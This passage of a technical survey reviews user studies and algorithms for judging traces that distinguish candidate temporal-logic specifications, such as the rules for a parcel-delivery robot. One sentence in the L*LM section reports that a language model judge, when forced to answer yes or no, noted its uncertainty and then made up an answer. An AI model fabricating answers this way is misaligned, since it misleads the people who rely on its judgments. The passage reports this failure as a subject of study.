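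The scores seemed to fall into two groups, though the researchers judged this by eye and did not run a dip test, a statistical check for more than one peak. Thirty-six workers scored below 68%, one scored between 68% and 74%, and the rest scored higher. The researchers noted that Kittur and colleagues had put the share of disingenuous workers on Mechanical Turk at 40%, close to the 36% in the low group. From this they concluded that a genuine user would judge 75–100% of paths correctly.

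This conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Once the low group is removed, the remaining scores start at about 75% because the gap ends there. The low scores would also look much the same whether the workers were careless or confused. Someone who guesses on 38 yes-or-no questions will usually score between 34% and 66%. Someone who tries hard but is right only 60% of the time will score below 68% about four times out of five.

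Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, checked effort separately from accuracy. They showed crowd workers examples of a hidden set of rules and then asked them to classify new examples. To exclude people who weren't trying, they read the workers' written answers without seeing the scores, and kept anyone who had stated at least one rule or pattern of their own. On the hardest rules, about the layout of a town, the 29 workers who passed this check got 45% right at the first attempt and 55% at the second (guessing would get 50%). Two students with formal methods training worked on the same rules during a video call. Both got half the answers right on every test, though one spent close to an hour on them.

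The workers who judged robot paths had an easier task because they could read the command, so this doesn't prove that the 36 low scorers were sincere. But sincere people clearly can score at chance. If the low group averaged 50% and the others 87%, the average over all 100 workers would be about 74%. Without a separate check on effort, there is no good reason to ignore that figure.

Danas and colleagues call their estimate conservative because real users would be judging their own commands. Many workers commented that they would have worded the command differently, so some of the "wrong" answers may be disagreements about English. But each score averages easy and hard paths together. A worker who is right on every obvious path and guesses on the remaining two fifths would also score 80% on average. Paths that separate two similar formulas are likely to be among the hard ones.

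### Minimal and maximal examples

*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) compared minimal and maximal examples in a university course on logic for computer systems. The students had written an Alloy specification of a simple garbage collector, which frees a memory cell once no other cell refers to it. Such a collector fails to free cells that refer to each other in a cycle, because each still has another cell referring to it. The students looked at counterexamples containing cycles and had to write a constraint that rules out cycles of every length. They could switch back to Alloy's ordinary output at any time.

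| | Minimal examples | Maximal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Students who started | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Stayed and ruled out all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Stayed and ruled out only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Stayed and proposed an irrelevant repair | 1 | 8 |

Among the students who stayed, 3 of 7 succeeded with minimal examples and 2 of 15 with maximal ones. These numbers are too small to show which kind works better, and the students who stayed may have been unusually patient or able. In both groups, about one in twelve of all the students who started found the repair with the examples they were given. The difference in how many gave up, 80% with minimal examples and 40% with maximal ones, is much harder to attribute to chance. Many students said that the output frustrated them.

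The researchers suggest that minimal examples drew attention to the smallest cycle, a cell that refers to itself. The first maximal example also contained cycles of two and three cells, but its three self-references stood out more. The two-cell cycle may also have been harder to notice because Alloy draws it as a single line with an arrowhead at each end.

An owner who answers a query doesn't have to generalize from one example, because the program does that. A narrow example is therefore less of a problem in a query loop, as long as the owner judges it correctly. The students' frustration may matter more, since a loop can require a dozen or more judgments.

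A year earlier, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (Danas, 2016) had reported better results for minimal examples. Hundreds of Mechanical Turk workers read a specification in English, saw examples in which it failed, and had to find the faulty part. For the rules of a grade book, they needed an average of 2.5 attempts with minimal examples and 3.6 with Alloy's ordinary ones. For an address book, the averages were 4.2 and 4.4, a difference that was not significant. The workers took about a minute and a half per task, and Danas suspects that they didn't read the examples carefully. The fault in the grade book was that students could grade their own work, which a worker might guess without looking at any example.

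Danas also asked people which examples they preferred. Eighteen experts showed no consistent preference for one size. When 200 crowd workers ranked examples, a large example received 66 votes in the last round and a minimal one received 63. Some people liked having only the necessary facts, while others felt more confident with a larger example.

### Rules in English, with and without highlighting

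For the second half of the 2017 paper, Danas and colleagues trained 320 Mechanical Turk workers on English versions of the address book and grade book rules. They added one rule at a time, and at each step the workers sorted examples into those that fitted the rules so far and those that didn't. After the first step, every example that didn't fit broke only the new rule. Such an example separates the specification with the new rule from the one without it, much as a distinguishing trace separates two candidate formulas.

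The researchers kept the 192 workers whose weighted accuracy reached 55% on the address book or 70% on the grade book, thresholds they chose after looking at the scores. This removed 40% and 39% of the workers, which the researchers again describe as in line with Kittur and colleagues' figure. But they could have removed that share from any set of scores by moving the threshold.

After the training, each worker saw a forbidden situation and had to say which rule forbade it. Some workers saw an unsatisfiable core of the rules, while others saw the situation's provenance, which highlights only the rules responsible in that example. All the training examples were minimal, so this experiment didn't test minimality.

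| | Unsatisfiable core | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 correct (18%) | 25 of 46 correct (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 correct (43%) | 32 of 44 correct (73%) |

For the address book, the provenance display highlighted only the correct rule, and 21 of the 46 workers still chose another. The university students did a related exercise on a formal specification, in which the core worked at least as well as provenance. Of the 28 students who saw the core, 22 chose the right repair, compared with 23 of the 35 who saw provenance. Highlighting the steps on which two formulas disagree might therefore help the robot's owner, but they could still misjudge those steps.

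### Several examples at once, and examples that break a rule

A query loop normally shows one trace at a time. Dyer and colleagues tested whether people learn more from several examples at once, or from examples labelled as invalid. They recruited 848 people through Prolific, a site for online studies, and kept about 30 for each combination of display and rules. The participants never saw the rules. Most looked through 12 examples and then classified eight new ones as valid or invalid. Anyone who made a mistake went through the examples and the test a second time.

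Showing three or six valid examples on one screen made no difference. Invalid examples seemed to help. The table gives the average score on the first test for people who saw one example at a time:

| Hidden rules about | All examples valid | Every third example invalid |
|---|---|---|
| creatures that sing while eating | 69% | 77% |
| creatures at a family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| a spaceship's route | 72% | 76% |

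Only the difference for the family dinner was statistically significant. In both sets of rules about creatures, one person in the group that saw only valid examples got everything right on the first attempt, compared with eight and nine in the groups that also saw invalid ones.

Each invalid example broke exactly one rule. In another display, people could press a button to turn the invalid example into a similar valid one. For the singing creatures, this made scores worse, significantly so on the second test. For the spaceship, the display with the button had the highest average score of all seven, but the differences weren't significant.

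The percentages don't predict how well an owner would judge a trace, because the participants had to discover the rules, whereas an owner already has a requirement and has to apply it. A program could still use contrast by showing the trace in question next to one the owner has already approved. For {p}; {p}; {d}, that could be the demonstration {p}; {d}, which makes the extra pickup easy to spot. But the pairing may also influence the answer. In a think-aloud follow-up, students who saw several examples together assumed the researchers had grouped them to illustrate a particular rule. An owner might similarly take the extra pickup as a hint that something is wrong with the trace.

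### Names, stories and layout

The rules for the singing creatures and the family dinner are the same specification with different names, with "sings to" in one version replaced by "is the parent of" in the other. For one group of participants, the share of correct answers to one test question still differed by 50 percentage points between the two versions. Dyer and colleagues point out that people already expect family trees to have no cycles, but have no such expectation about who sings to whom.

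Danas found that the story could matter more than the choice of examples. Workers looked for the same fault in three stories, about a catalogue, a set of linked web pages and a postal system. With examples that contained several faults, 23% found it in the web pages and 70% in the postal system. Averaged over the three stories, the rate for each of the four kinds of example was between 40% and 49%. In the postal story, an empty address book entry became a missing post office, which probably seemed more alarming.

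These experiments count an answer as wrong if it follows everyday expectations instead of the stated rules. In a query loop, the owner's expectations may be what the program needs to learn. Answering from expectations becomes a problem when the wording or display makes the owner imagine a different situation from the one the robot will face. For example, if the label for p is "takes a parcel", an owner might imagine theft, while "loads a parcel" suggests routine work.

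People also read meaning into incidental features of a picture. In Dyer and colleagues' study, 30 of the 224 participants who saw the singing creatures inferred a rule from where the software placed them on the screen. One wrote that the creatures at the bottom could not sing to those at the top. The researchers had kept the layout consistent to make the examples easier to compare.

### Common misreadings of temporal formulas

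The surveys in *Little Tricky Logic* make it possible to compare judging traces with reading and writing formulas, because the same people did all three. The traces had four steps followed by a fifth that repeated for ever, and each step showed which of three coloured lights were on, or the state of a locomotive's engine, door and headlight. The table gives the share of answers with errors:

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
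|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a trace against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The top row includes only answers that pointed to a particular misreading, so the full error rate may be higher. The questions in the three rows also differ in difficulty. Still, the gap between 12% and 47% supports asking people about traces instead of having them write formulas.

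About three fifths of the misreadings in the top row concerned "until". Many people thought that φ U ψ is true even if ψ never happens, as long as φ stays true. On that reading, B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) would accept a robot that picks up a parcel and then does nothing for ever. Another misreading was that φ must stop being true when ψ becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, presented this reading alongside the correct one in a talk about teaching LTL. The formula c U d accepts the trace {c}; {c, d}, in which the robot is still carrying the parcel at the moment of delivery, but someone with the misreading would reject it.

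People also read formulas as if they contained extra operators. Some took a single proposition to mean that it is true at some point, although it applies only to step 0. Others read a formula about one step as a statement about every step. A few thought that FG φ requires φ to stay true once it first becomes true, so they rejected traces in which a light flickered before staying on.

Experts also make such mistakes, though less often. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed three audiences familiar with LTL on their understanding of LTLf and again found errors among experts.

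The robot's owner never sees a formula, so these misreadings can't directly affect how they judge a trace. But the misreadings can affect the candidate formulas if a person wrote or translated them. The English word "until" also has more than one reading. A program with c U d as a candidate could therefore add c U (d ∧ ¬c) and a version that doesn't require a delivery, then ask about traces that distinguish the three.

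In the 2021 student survey, 13 of the 57 students gave answers that showed confusion about the trace notation. Each trace was a line of letters in brackets, and nothing on the line showed that the last step repeats. The survey of researchers used pictures with arrows between the steps. The researchers made fewer errors, but they also knew more about LTL, so the lower error rate can't be credited to the pictures.

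### Judging a whole specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave people a harder task. They showed 62 participants the starting position in a grid game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan satisfies it", or "invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses".

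Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants gave more correct than incorrect answers on valid specifications, but the reverse was true for those that allowed a loss. Their confidence hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

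Translating the specification into indented English or drawing it as a decision tree didn't significantly change accuracy. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, here meaning the teaching method in which people learn by working through exercises. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who had no active learning, those who had it, and those who also received feedback.

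Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A program that asks distinguishing queries does the search they skipped. Its solver finds a trace on which something might go wrong, and the person only has to judge that trace. Low accuracy on whole specifications is therefore a reason to use such queries, but it is weak evidence of how accurately people would answer them. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example executions alongside specifications and asking people which of several specifications is valid.

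The tendency to approve could carry over to single traces. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace judgments from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that people had more difficulty judging traces that violated the formula than traces that satisfied it. In one of the three rounds, correct answers about violating traces didn't significantly outnumber incorrect ones. However, the most common misreading of "until" could produce this pattern by itself, because it makes a formula seem to allow traces that it rules out. An owner who judges a trace against their own requirement has no formula to misread, so they would show the same pattern only if people have a general tendency to say yes.

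### Judging against one's own requirement

The table-setting study by Shah and colleagues comes closer to real use, because each participant taught a robot by giving demonstrations and judging its queries. But the researchers told participants which arrangement to teach. This made it possible to check what the robot had learned, but it also meant participants didn't have to decide what they wanted.

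People may not have decided exactly what they want before they see a trace. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) let users set constraints on a robot's movements through a graphical interface, then revised those constraints with a method that learns from the users' preferences. If the robot's owner has said "one parcel at a time" and then approves {p}; {p}; {d}, they may have misread the trace, or they may have realized that carrying two parcels is fine. A study that scores answers against the original statement would count both as errors.

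A study of real owners could partly tell these cases apart. It could repeat a few traces later in the session, ask for a reason after each answer, and let people revise earlier answers. If someone gives different answers to the same trace without noticing, one of the answers was probably a slip. If they can explain the change, the program should keep the new answer. Someone could also answer consistently but misunderstand the display in the same way each time, which only their reasons would reveal.

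## Distinguishing traces that draw uninformative or wrong answers

Even when a trace distinguishes two formulas, the owner's answer can eliminate the one they meant. The identification theorem assumes that the owner judges every trace correctly and that the judgment concerns the difference between the two formulas. Either assumption can fail, even on a one-step trace.

### Five queries that fail

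The trace {p} separates B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) from a weaker rule that forbids a second pickup before a delivery but doesn't require the delivery. Only the weaker rule accepts the trace. The owner sees the robot pick up a parcel, and then the display stops. Under LTLf the behaviour ends there, so the parcel never arrives. An owner who takes the trace for a snapshot will assume that the delivery is still to come and approve the trace, which eliminates B. A longer trace doesn't help, because if the robot can't pick up and deliver in the same step, every trace that separates these two rules ends with a delivery pending. The display therefore has to show what the end means, for instance that the shift is over.

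Let w stand for "the robot drives over a wet floor". B accepts {p}; {w}; {d}, and G(p → X d) rejects it because the delivery comes one step late. An owner who means B may still reject the trace because of the wet floor, and the program then deletes B. If an acceptable trace has to satisfy all the owner's rules, an approval shows that the trace satisfies the rule in question, but a rejection is less reliable evidence because the trace may have broken a different rule.

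Some traces have no right answer because the person hasn't decided whether to allow them. Suppose one candidate is A = G(p → F d), and the other adds that the robot makes no delivery before its first pickup. They disagree on {d}, where the robot delivers a parcel left on board from the day before. The owner said "After a pickup, make a delivery" and may never have thought about leftover parcels. Prasad, Austen and colleagues give a similar example in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, where someone who wants a text pattern that matches the countries of North America may not have decided whether to include the Caribbean. If the program accepts only yes or no, it records a guess as part of what the person meant.

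A person can also miss the step that matters. A accepts the trace {p}; {d}; {p}; {d}; {p}; {p}; {d}; {p}; {d}, but B rejects it because of the pickup in the sixth step. An owner who watches an animation of the trace may think the robot alternates between pickups and deliveries, and approve the trace.

In the last case, the owner makes no mistake, but either answer leaves the wrong formula. Suppose they want every delivery within two steps of the pickup, but the program's only candidates are A, which sets no deadline, and G(p → X d), which requires the delivery at the very next step. On the trace {p}; ∅; {d}, a yes leaves A and a no leaves G(p → X d).

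### What one wrong answer costs

A wrong answer permanently removes the target, so the loop succeeds only if every answer is correct. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that six are all correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To raise that to 90%, each answer would need a more than 98% chance of being correct.

Prasad and colleagues measured how often such a loop fails with people. Their tool, PICK, gets several candidates from a language model and asks the user to accept or reject examples that separate them. For their LTL test, they instead took the candidates from earlier surveys, including wrong translations written by people with LTL training. Fifty online workers, who were not assumed to know LTL, judged traces of three coloured lights against three English sentences. The candidates always included the right formula, but the loop ended on it in only 84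 of 150 cases (56%). People in the two earlier surveys, who had to write the formulas themselves, got 43% and 44% right. The loop compares well with writing LTL, although choosing from a list that contains the right formula is easier.

### Weighting candidates instead of deleting them

A program can give each candidate formula a probability and update it after each answer, as the robot that learned to set a table did. If answers are right with probability r, the program multiplies the probability of each formula that agrees with an answer by r and that of every other formula by 1 − r, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two candidates at even odds and r = 0.75, one answer raises the formula it favours to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A second answer raises that formula to 90%, or 9 to 1, if it agrees with the first, and restores even odds if it disagrees.

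Suppose the five original delivery candidates start with equal probabilities, r = 0.9, and the owner means B but approves {p}; {p}; {d} by mistake. B's probability drops from 20% to about 3%, whereas deletion would remove B at once. The owner then correctly approves {p}; ∅; {d}, rejects {p, d} and approves ∅, which leaves G(p → F X d) at 80% and B at 9%. If the program asks about two more traces with double pickups and the owner correctly rejects both, B rises to 81%. Recovering from the mistake brings the total to six questions, compared with two for deletion with correct answers.

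The update also assumes that errors are independent. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example of what happens when they aren't. A robot's sensor reading makes it 65% likely that the robot has reached the coffee machine. The robot stays where it is and gets the same reading twice more. The update treats each reading as fresh evidence and raises the probability to 88% and then 96%, although the robot has learned nothing new. (In their own experiments, this had little practical effect.)

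An owner who misunderstands the display will likewise give the same wrong answer each time. If all errors are of this kind, a second matching answer adds no information, and the probability stays at 75% instead of rising to 90%.

### Learners that tolerate wrong labels

Neider and Roy describe a method for learning from noisy examples. In one version, the learner returns the smallest formula that contradicts at most a chosen share of the labels.

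This works better with a large set of recorded examples than with a query loop, which may ask about each difference only once. Suppose that five labels fit both G(p → F X d) and B, and the sixth, the rejection of {p}; {p}; {d}, fits only B. If the learner tolerates one wrong label in six, both formulas qualify, and it returns the shorter one, G(p → F X d), disregarding the only label that distinguishes them. To correct any single wrong label, the program needs, for each pair of candidates, at least three labelled traces on which they disagree, so that two right labels can outvote a wrong one.

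*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for errors in the trace itself, for example from a faulty sensor. It assumes the true trace differs from the recorded one in at most k facts. A formula fits an acceptable example if it accepts at least one trace within k facts of the recorded one, and an unacceptable example if it rejects at least one such trace. In the paper's tests, the method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier learners did.

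The same idea could cover a person who overlooks one fact on the screen, but it would be too lenient for distinguishing traces. With k = 1, {p}; {p}; {d} stands for seven traces: itself and the six that differ from it by one fact. Neither answer would then separate A from B. If the owner approves the trace, B remains possible because the owner may have seen {p}; ∅; {d}. If the owner rejects it, A remains possible because they may have seen {p}; {p}; ∅.

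Parac and colleagues instead attach a penalty to each example. Their learner minimizes the length of the reward machine's rules plus the penalties of the examples it fails to explain. They show that the learner can reject true evidence even without noise. In their example, the robot succeeds if it reaches either of two places, and the learner has seen one success at each. Ignoring one success adds 5 to the total, while an extra rule that covers it adds 6, so the learner keeps a machine that recognizes only one place. As further runs change the penalties, the learner can switch between the two wrong machines forever, though Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

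### Requiring two contradictions

PICK deletes a candidate only after two answers contradict it. In early trials, one contradiction was enough, and many participants ended up with no candidates. Raising the threshold to two reduced the share of such participants by 27% on average, ranging from 4% to 52% across problems and versions of the tool.

Users pay for this with more judgments. In the LTL test, participants who found the right formula judged a median of 8 traces for a list of 3 candidates, 16 for a list of 7, and 14 for a list of 9. Deletion after one contradiction would take at most 2, 6 and 8. (Part of the increase comes from a separate rule, under which PICK selected a formula only if it accepted at least four of the traces that the user approved.)

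A second contradiction isn't always available. The text patterns a* ("any number of a's") and a+ ("at least one a") differ only on the empty text. In such cases PICK lowers its threshold to the number of examples that separate the candidates, which here is one. Pairs that differ on a single corner case therefore have no protection against a single wrong answer, though people may need it most for these pairs.

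PICK also keeps all past answers on the screen and lets users change them. It continues to count votes for deleted candidates, so a corrected answer can restore one. Participants made few such corrections. To support them, a learner with millions of formulas would have to store or regenerate every formula it had deleted.

If the answers eliminate every candidate, the program can report that something has gone wrong. In one PICK test, participants needed a pattern for valid calendar dates, and none of the four candidates was right. Of the participants who chose from the printed list, 26% recognized this. Of those who judged examples, 70% correctly eliminated all four candidates when they could see the list, and 66% did so when they could not.

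People also sometimes eliminated every candidate even though the right one was among them. In a test on access-control policies, which state who may do what with a document or a server, this happened two to four times as often among people who judged examples as among those who chose from the list. When no candidate is left, the output doesn't show whether the right one was missing or an answer was wrong, but at least the program doesn't return a wrong formula.

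### Allowing "unsure"

Suppose an owner knows the answer for 80% of traces and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses are correct, so 90% of the answers are correct, and six answers in a row are all correct 53% of the time. If the owner says "unsure" instead of guessing, every answer they do give is correct, and the program needs 7.5 questions on average to collect six answers. Allowing "unsure" works only if other traces separate the same formulas and people know when they are guessing. Participants in the capture-the-flag study were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

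Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, tested the option of answering "unsure" with a language model as the teacher. A robot on a grid had to avoid lava, reach a charger, and dry off before charging if it had been in water. When the model had to answer yes or no, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer, so the learned automaton contained rules that neither the instructions nor the examples justified. Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results.

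Their main learner asks about traces that separate its remaining candidates, so it can skip an "unsure" answer and ask about another trace. The classic L* algorithm cannot handle a missing answer, so they counted "unsure" as "no" there.

PICK also has an "unsure" button, which participants used, but Prasad and colleagues didn't measure its effect on accuracy. If someone answers "unsure" to every trace that separates two formulas, both formulas remain. The robot can still obey both if some feasible behaviour satisfies them. For the leftover parcel, it would make no delivery before the first pickup, although the owner might have been happy to let it deliver the parcel.

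### Comparing two traces

PICK shows two examples at a time, and the user judges each one. Prasad and colleagues base this on psychological research which found that comparing things side by side helps people notice small differences. They didn't test this against showing one example at a time.

A program can also ask which of two traces the owner prefers. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines such comparisons with yes-or-no labels, and cites earlier studies in which people made fewer mistakes with comparisons. The method assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one, so if the owner prefers trace x to trace y, the program can delete every formula that accepts y and rejects x.

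A preference between two traces often gives less information than a label. Suppose the program shows the traces {p}; {d} and {p}; {p}; {d}, and the owner prefers the first. This fits B, which accepts only the first, but it also fits A, which accepts both, since people can prefer one of two acceptable traces. A strict preference is sure to rule out one of two formulas only if each formula accepts a trace that the other rejects. For example, F d accepts {p}; ∅; {d} and rejects ∅, while G(p → X d) does the opposite. No such pair of traces exists for A and B, because B implies A.

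Shah and colleagues used a program as the teacher to measure how many extra comparisons a learner needs for each label it saves. They penalized labels more and more heavily relative to comparisons, so that the learner would ask for fewer labels. On a robot task, saving one label took about two extra comparisons. On seven small automata that researchers often use as a benchmark, the number varied widely. One automaton took 4.2 labels instead of 11.4, plus 9.1 comparisons, while another took 12.2 labels instead of 18.7, plus 78.7 comparisons.

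Comparisons can expose mistakes when the owner's answers contradict each other. For example, an owner might prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, or prefer a trace they rejected to one they approved. When no automaton fits all the answers, the learner extracts an unsatisfiable core to find a set of conflicting answers, which it can then drop or ask the owner to correct. Dropping the whole set also discards correct answers, and in a simulation the number of queries grew with the error rate. This method can't find a wrong answer that fits another candidate, because such an answer causes no contradiction.

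### Marking the step where the formulas part

Formula progression can show which step to highlight. After the sixth step of the nine-step trace above, B progresses to "false", while A can still come true. The program can mark the pickup at that step and the one before it. The trace {p} has no such step. B and the weaker rule could both still come true, and they differ only because the trace ends, so the program should mark the end.

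PICK can highlight the differences between two examples, but Prasad and colleagues didn't test this feature separately. The closest evidence is the study in which highlighting the responsible rules in an example worked better than showing an unsatisfiable core. A highlight also suggests what to object to, so the program could mark steps in the same way on traces it predicts the owner will approve.

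### Asking for the reason

If the owner gives the wet floor as the reason for rejecting the trace, and neither candidate contains w, the program can set the rejection aside and show the same delivery on a dry floor.

Roy and Huang's learner asks for a more limited kind of explanation, called a hint, at two levels. At Level 1, it asks whether something undesired happens, something required is missing, events come in the wrong order, a task stays unfinished, or something happens too often or not often enough. The teacher can answer yes, no or unsure. Each kind of problem corresponds to a family of formulas. "Something required is missing", for example, covers F d and G(p → F d). After a yes, the learner asks at Level 2 which events are involved. The reply must then be translated into a formula that every acceptable trace satisfies, a step Roy and Huang take as given.

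The learner can use hints for ranking or pruning. In ranking, it compares the current formula first with rivals that need the fewest changes to fit a hinted family. In pruning, it searches only the hinted families at first, and widens the search only if no formula there fits the labels. A Level 2 hint restricts the search to formulas that reject every short trace the hint rejects.

A program that knew the target gave the hints. The table shows the results when the learner compared its current formula with every rival:

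| Hint | Unrestricted traces: target found | Labels | Environments: target found | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct Level 1, ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct Level 1, pruning | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Incorrect Level 1, ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Incorrect Level 1, pruning | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |
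| Incorrect Level 2, pruning | 58 of 100 | 15.1 | not reported | not reported |

Correct pruning hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16% and the number of generated formulas by about a fifth. Only some targets had correct Level 2 hints. For those targets, the hints cut the average number of labels from 16.0 to 14.1 on unrestricted traces and from 13.7 to 11.9 in environments. Adding Level 1 hints made almost no further difference.

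Incorrect pruning hints lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%. The learner rarely detects that a hint is wrong, because some formula in the wrong family usually fits the few labels it has. In environments, the runs with incorrect pruning hints needed the fewest labels and missed the target most often.

Some of these failures would never matter to a user. For example, with the target GF a and the incorrect hint F a, the learner returned FG a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace. Roy and Huang chose incorrect Level 2 hints that were wrong on as few short traces as possible, so the 58% applies to hints that are nearly right.

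Ranking hints did no harm even when they were incorrect, but they saved almost no labels when the learner compared all rivals. They were more useful when the learner stopped after three rivals without a question. In that setting, correct hints raised the number of successful runs in environments from 40 to 64 of 80. Neither kind of hint changes a label, so a hint can't restore a target that a wrong answer has deleted.

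## Language models as judges of distinguishing traces

A language model can turn one English sentence into several candidate formulas, and it can also judge the traces that separate them. Danas and colleagues had to train a neural network on robot commands to get their ten candidates, while a general-purpose language model needs only a prompt. It can also answer hundreds of queries, which might bore a person. The whole process can then run without the person who knows what the sentence was supposed to mean, and that is a danger.

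### Candidates from one sentence

Prasad and colleagues list several ways to get candidates for their tool, PICK. A program can ask different models, or ask one model repeatedly at a high temperature, which makes its output more random. It can also alter a formula, for instance by building in a known misreading of LTL. They find that about four candidates is a good default. If none of them fits and the user rewords the request, PICK applies the user's earlier judgments to the new candidates.

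A model's candidates tend to look plausible even when they are wrong. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an app designer who explains that users who log in stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. ChatGPT proposed F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), where p stands for logging in, q for continued use, r for expiry and s for logging out. Any trace that contains a step without a login satisfies this formula, because the implication is true at that step.

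Gupta and colleagues' tool, Janaka, takes pieces of such formulas as templates and uses a constraint solver to find a formula that fits the recorded sessions better. Here it returned G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))), which is too strict. Someone who logs in, logs out and leaves produces {p, q}; {s}; ∅. The designer's explanation allows this, but the formula rejects it because the last step has no use, expiry or logout. Showing the designer this one trace would have exposed the error. (Overall, Janaka's formulas were better than the model's own in 12 of 17 case studies.)

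Models produce worse candidate formulas from longer texts. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 5,900 pairs of English texts and formulas. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' success rate fell as the texts got longer and the formulas got larger and more deeply nested.

### How NeuroSTAR works

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use language models for both jobs. Their system takes an English text and a list of propositions with descriptions, and works in rounds:

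1. Four generators each write an LTLf formula. They are two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at a low and a high temperature, with five worked examples in the prompt. A program returns any formula that has a syntax error or uses a proposition not on the list.
2. The program turns the formulas into DFAs and builds two difference automata for each candidate. One accepts the traces that this candidate alone accepts. The other accepts the traces that this candidate rejects and at least one other accepts.
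3. From each difference automaton, the program lists all accepted traces of up to five steps. It then picks at most five that together use as many of the automaton's transitions, or edges, as possible.
4. Model judges compare each trace with the English text. For a trace that only one candidate accepts, they decide whether to keep it, and for a trace that a candidate misses, whether to add it. The design calls for a majority vote, but in the experiments Kimi K2.5 was the only judge.
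5. Each generator receives the verdicts on its formula, the judge's reasons and all four formulas without their authors' names. It then writes a new formula.

The rounds end when the four formulas are equivalent. They can also end earlier, once at least three candidates are stable, meaning that the judge suggests few changes to them. The program then picks the stable candidate closest to the others and returns it if at least one other stable candidate is close enough. It measures closeness by how much two formulas agree on short traces.

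Covering many edges gives more varied traces than always choosing the shortest one, but it doesn't make them more natural or feasible. The generators can write new formulas in every round, so the right formula doesn't have to be among the first four. In PICK, by contrast, the user has to reword the request to get new candidates.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot means B, and the four generators produce the formulas below. A judge who knows what the owner means would give these verdicts:

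| Candidate | Accepted by it alone | Missed by it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = G(p → F d) | {p, d} | none | remove {p, d} |
| G(p → F X d) | none | {p, d} | no change |
| B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) | none | {p, d} and {p}; {p}; {d} | no change |
| G(p → X d) | none | {p, d}, {p}; {p}; {d} and {p}; ∅; {d} | add {p}; ∅; {d} |

The second formula wrongly accepts the trace {p}; {p}; {d}. Its generator gets no correction because A accepts the trace too, so the trace doesn't distinguish the two formulas.

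This can lead to a wrong result even with a perfect judge. Suppose the next round produces two copies of G(p → F X d) and two of B. They disagree only on traces such as {p}; {p}; {d}, which now appear only among the behaviours that B misses. The judge correctly decides not to add them, so B is stable. G(p → F X d) is also stable, because its other copy accepts the same traces and the judge has nothing to remove. Each formula has a duplicate, so the program stops and may return either one. This assumes that a candidate with no traces to judge counts as stable, as it does when all four formulas are equivalent. Comparing the formulas in pairs would prevent the error, because the judge's rejection of those traces would then count against G(p → F X d).

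### Results on short sentences

Saha and colleagues first cleaned four existing collections of sentences paired with reference formulas. In one, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. They then made strict versions of two collections by removing sentences whose timing could reasonably be read in more than one way, and rewording seven sentences in which it was unclear what a word such as "there" referred to.

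They compared NeuroSTAR with two systems that draw on training data. AdaRule adds translation guidelines to the prompt, and LfF adds stored examples. The third comparison was plain few-shot prompting, in which the same models got the same number of worked examples and wrote one formula each. The table gives the percentage of final formulas equivalent to the reference:

| Collection | NeuroSTAR | Few-shot prompting | AdaRule | LfF |
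|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL, filtered | 87.8 | 86.2 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| SynthNL, filtered | 75.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 43.2 |
| SpecNL, filtered | 92.9 | 87.5 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| LangNL, filtered | 94.1 | 89.7 | 94.1 | 76.5 |
| ConfoNL, strict | 96.4 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 75.0 |
| SynthNL, strict | 100.0 | 97.4 | 81.6 | 75.5 |

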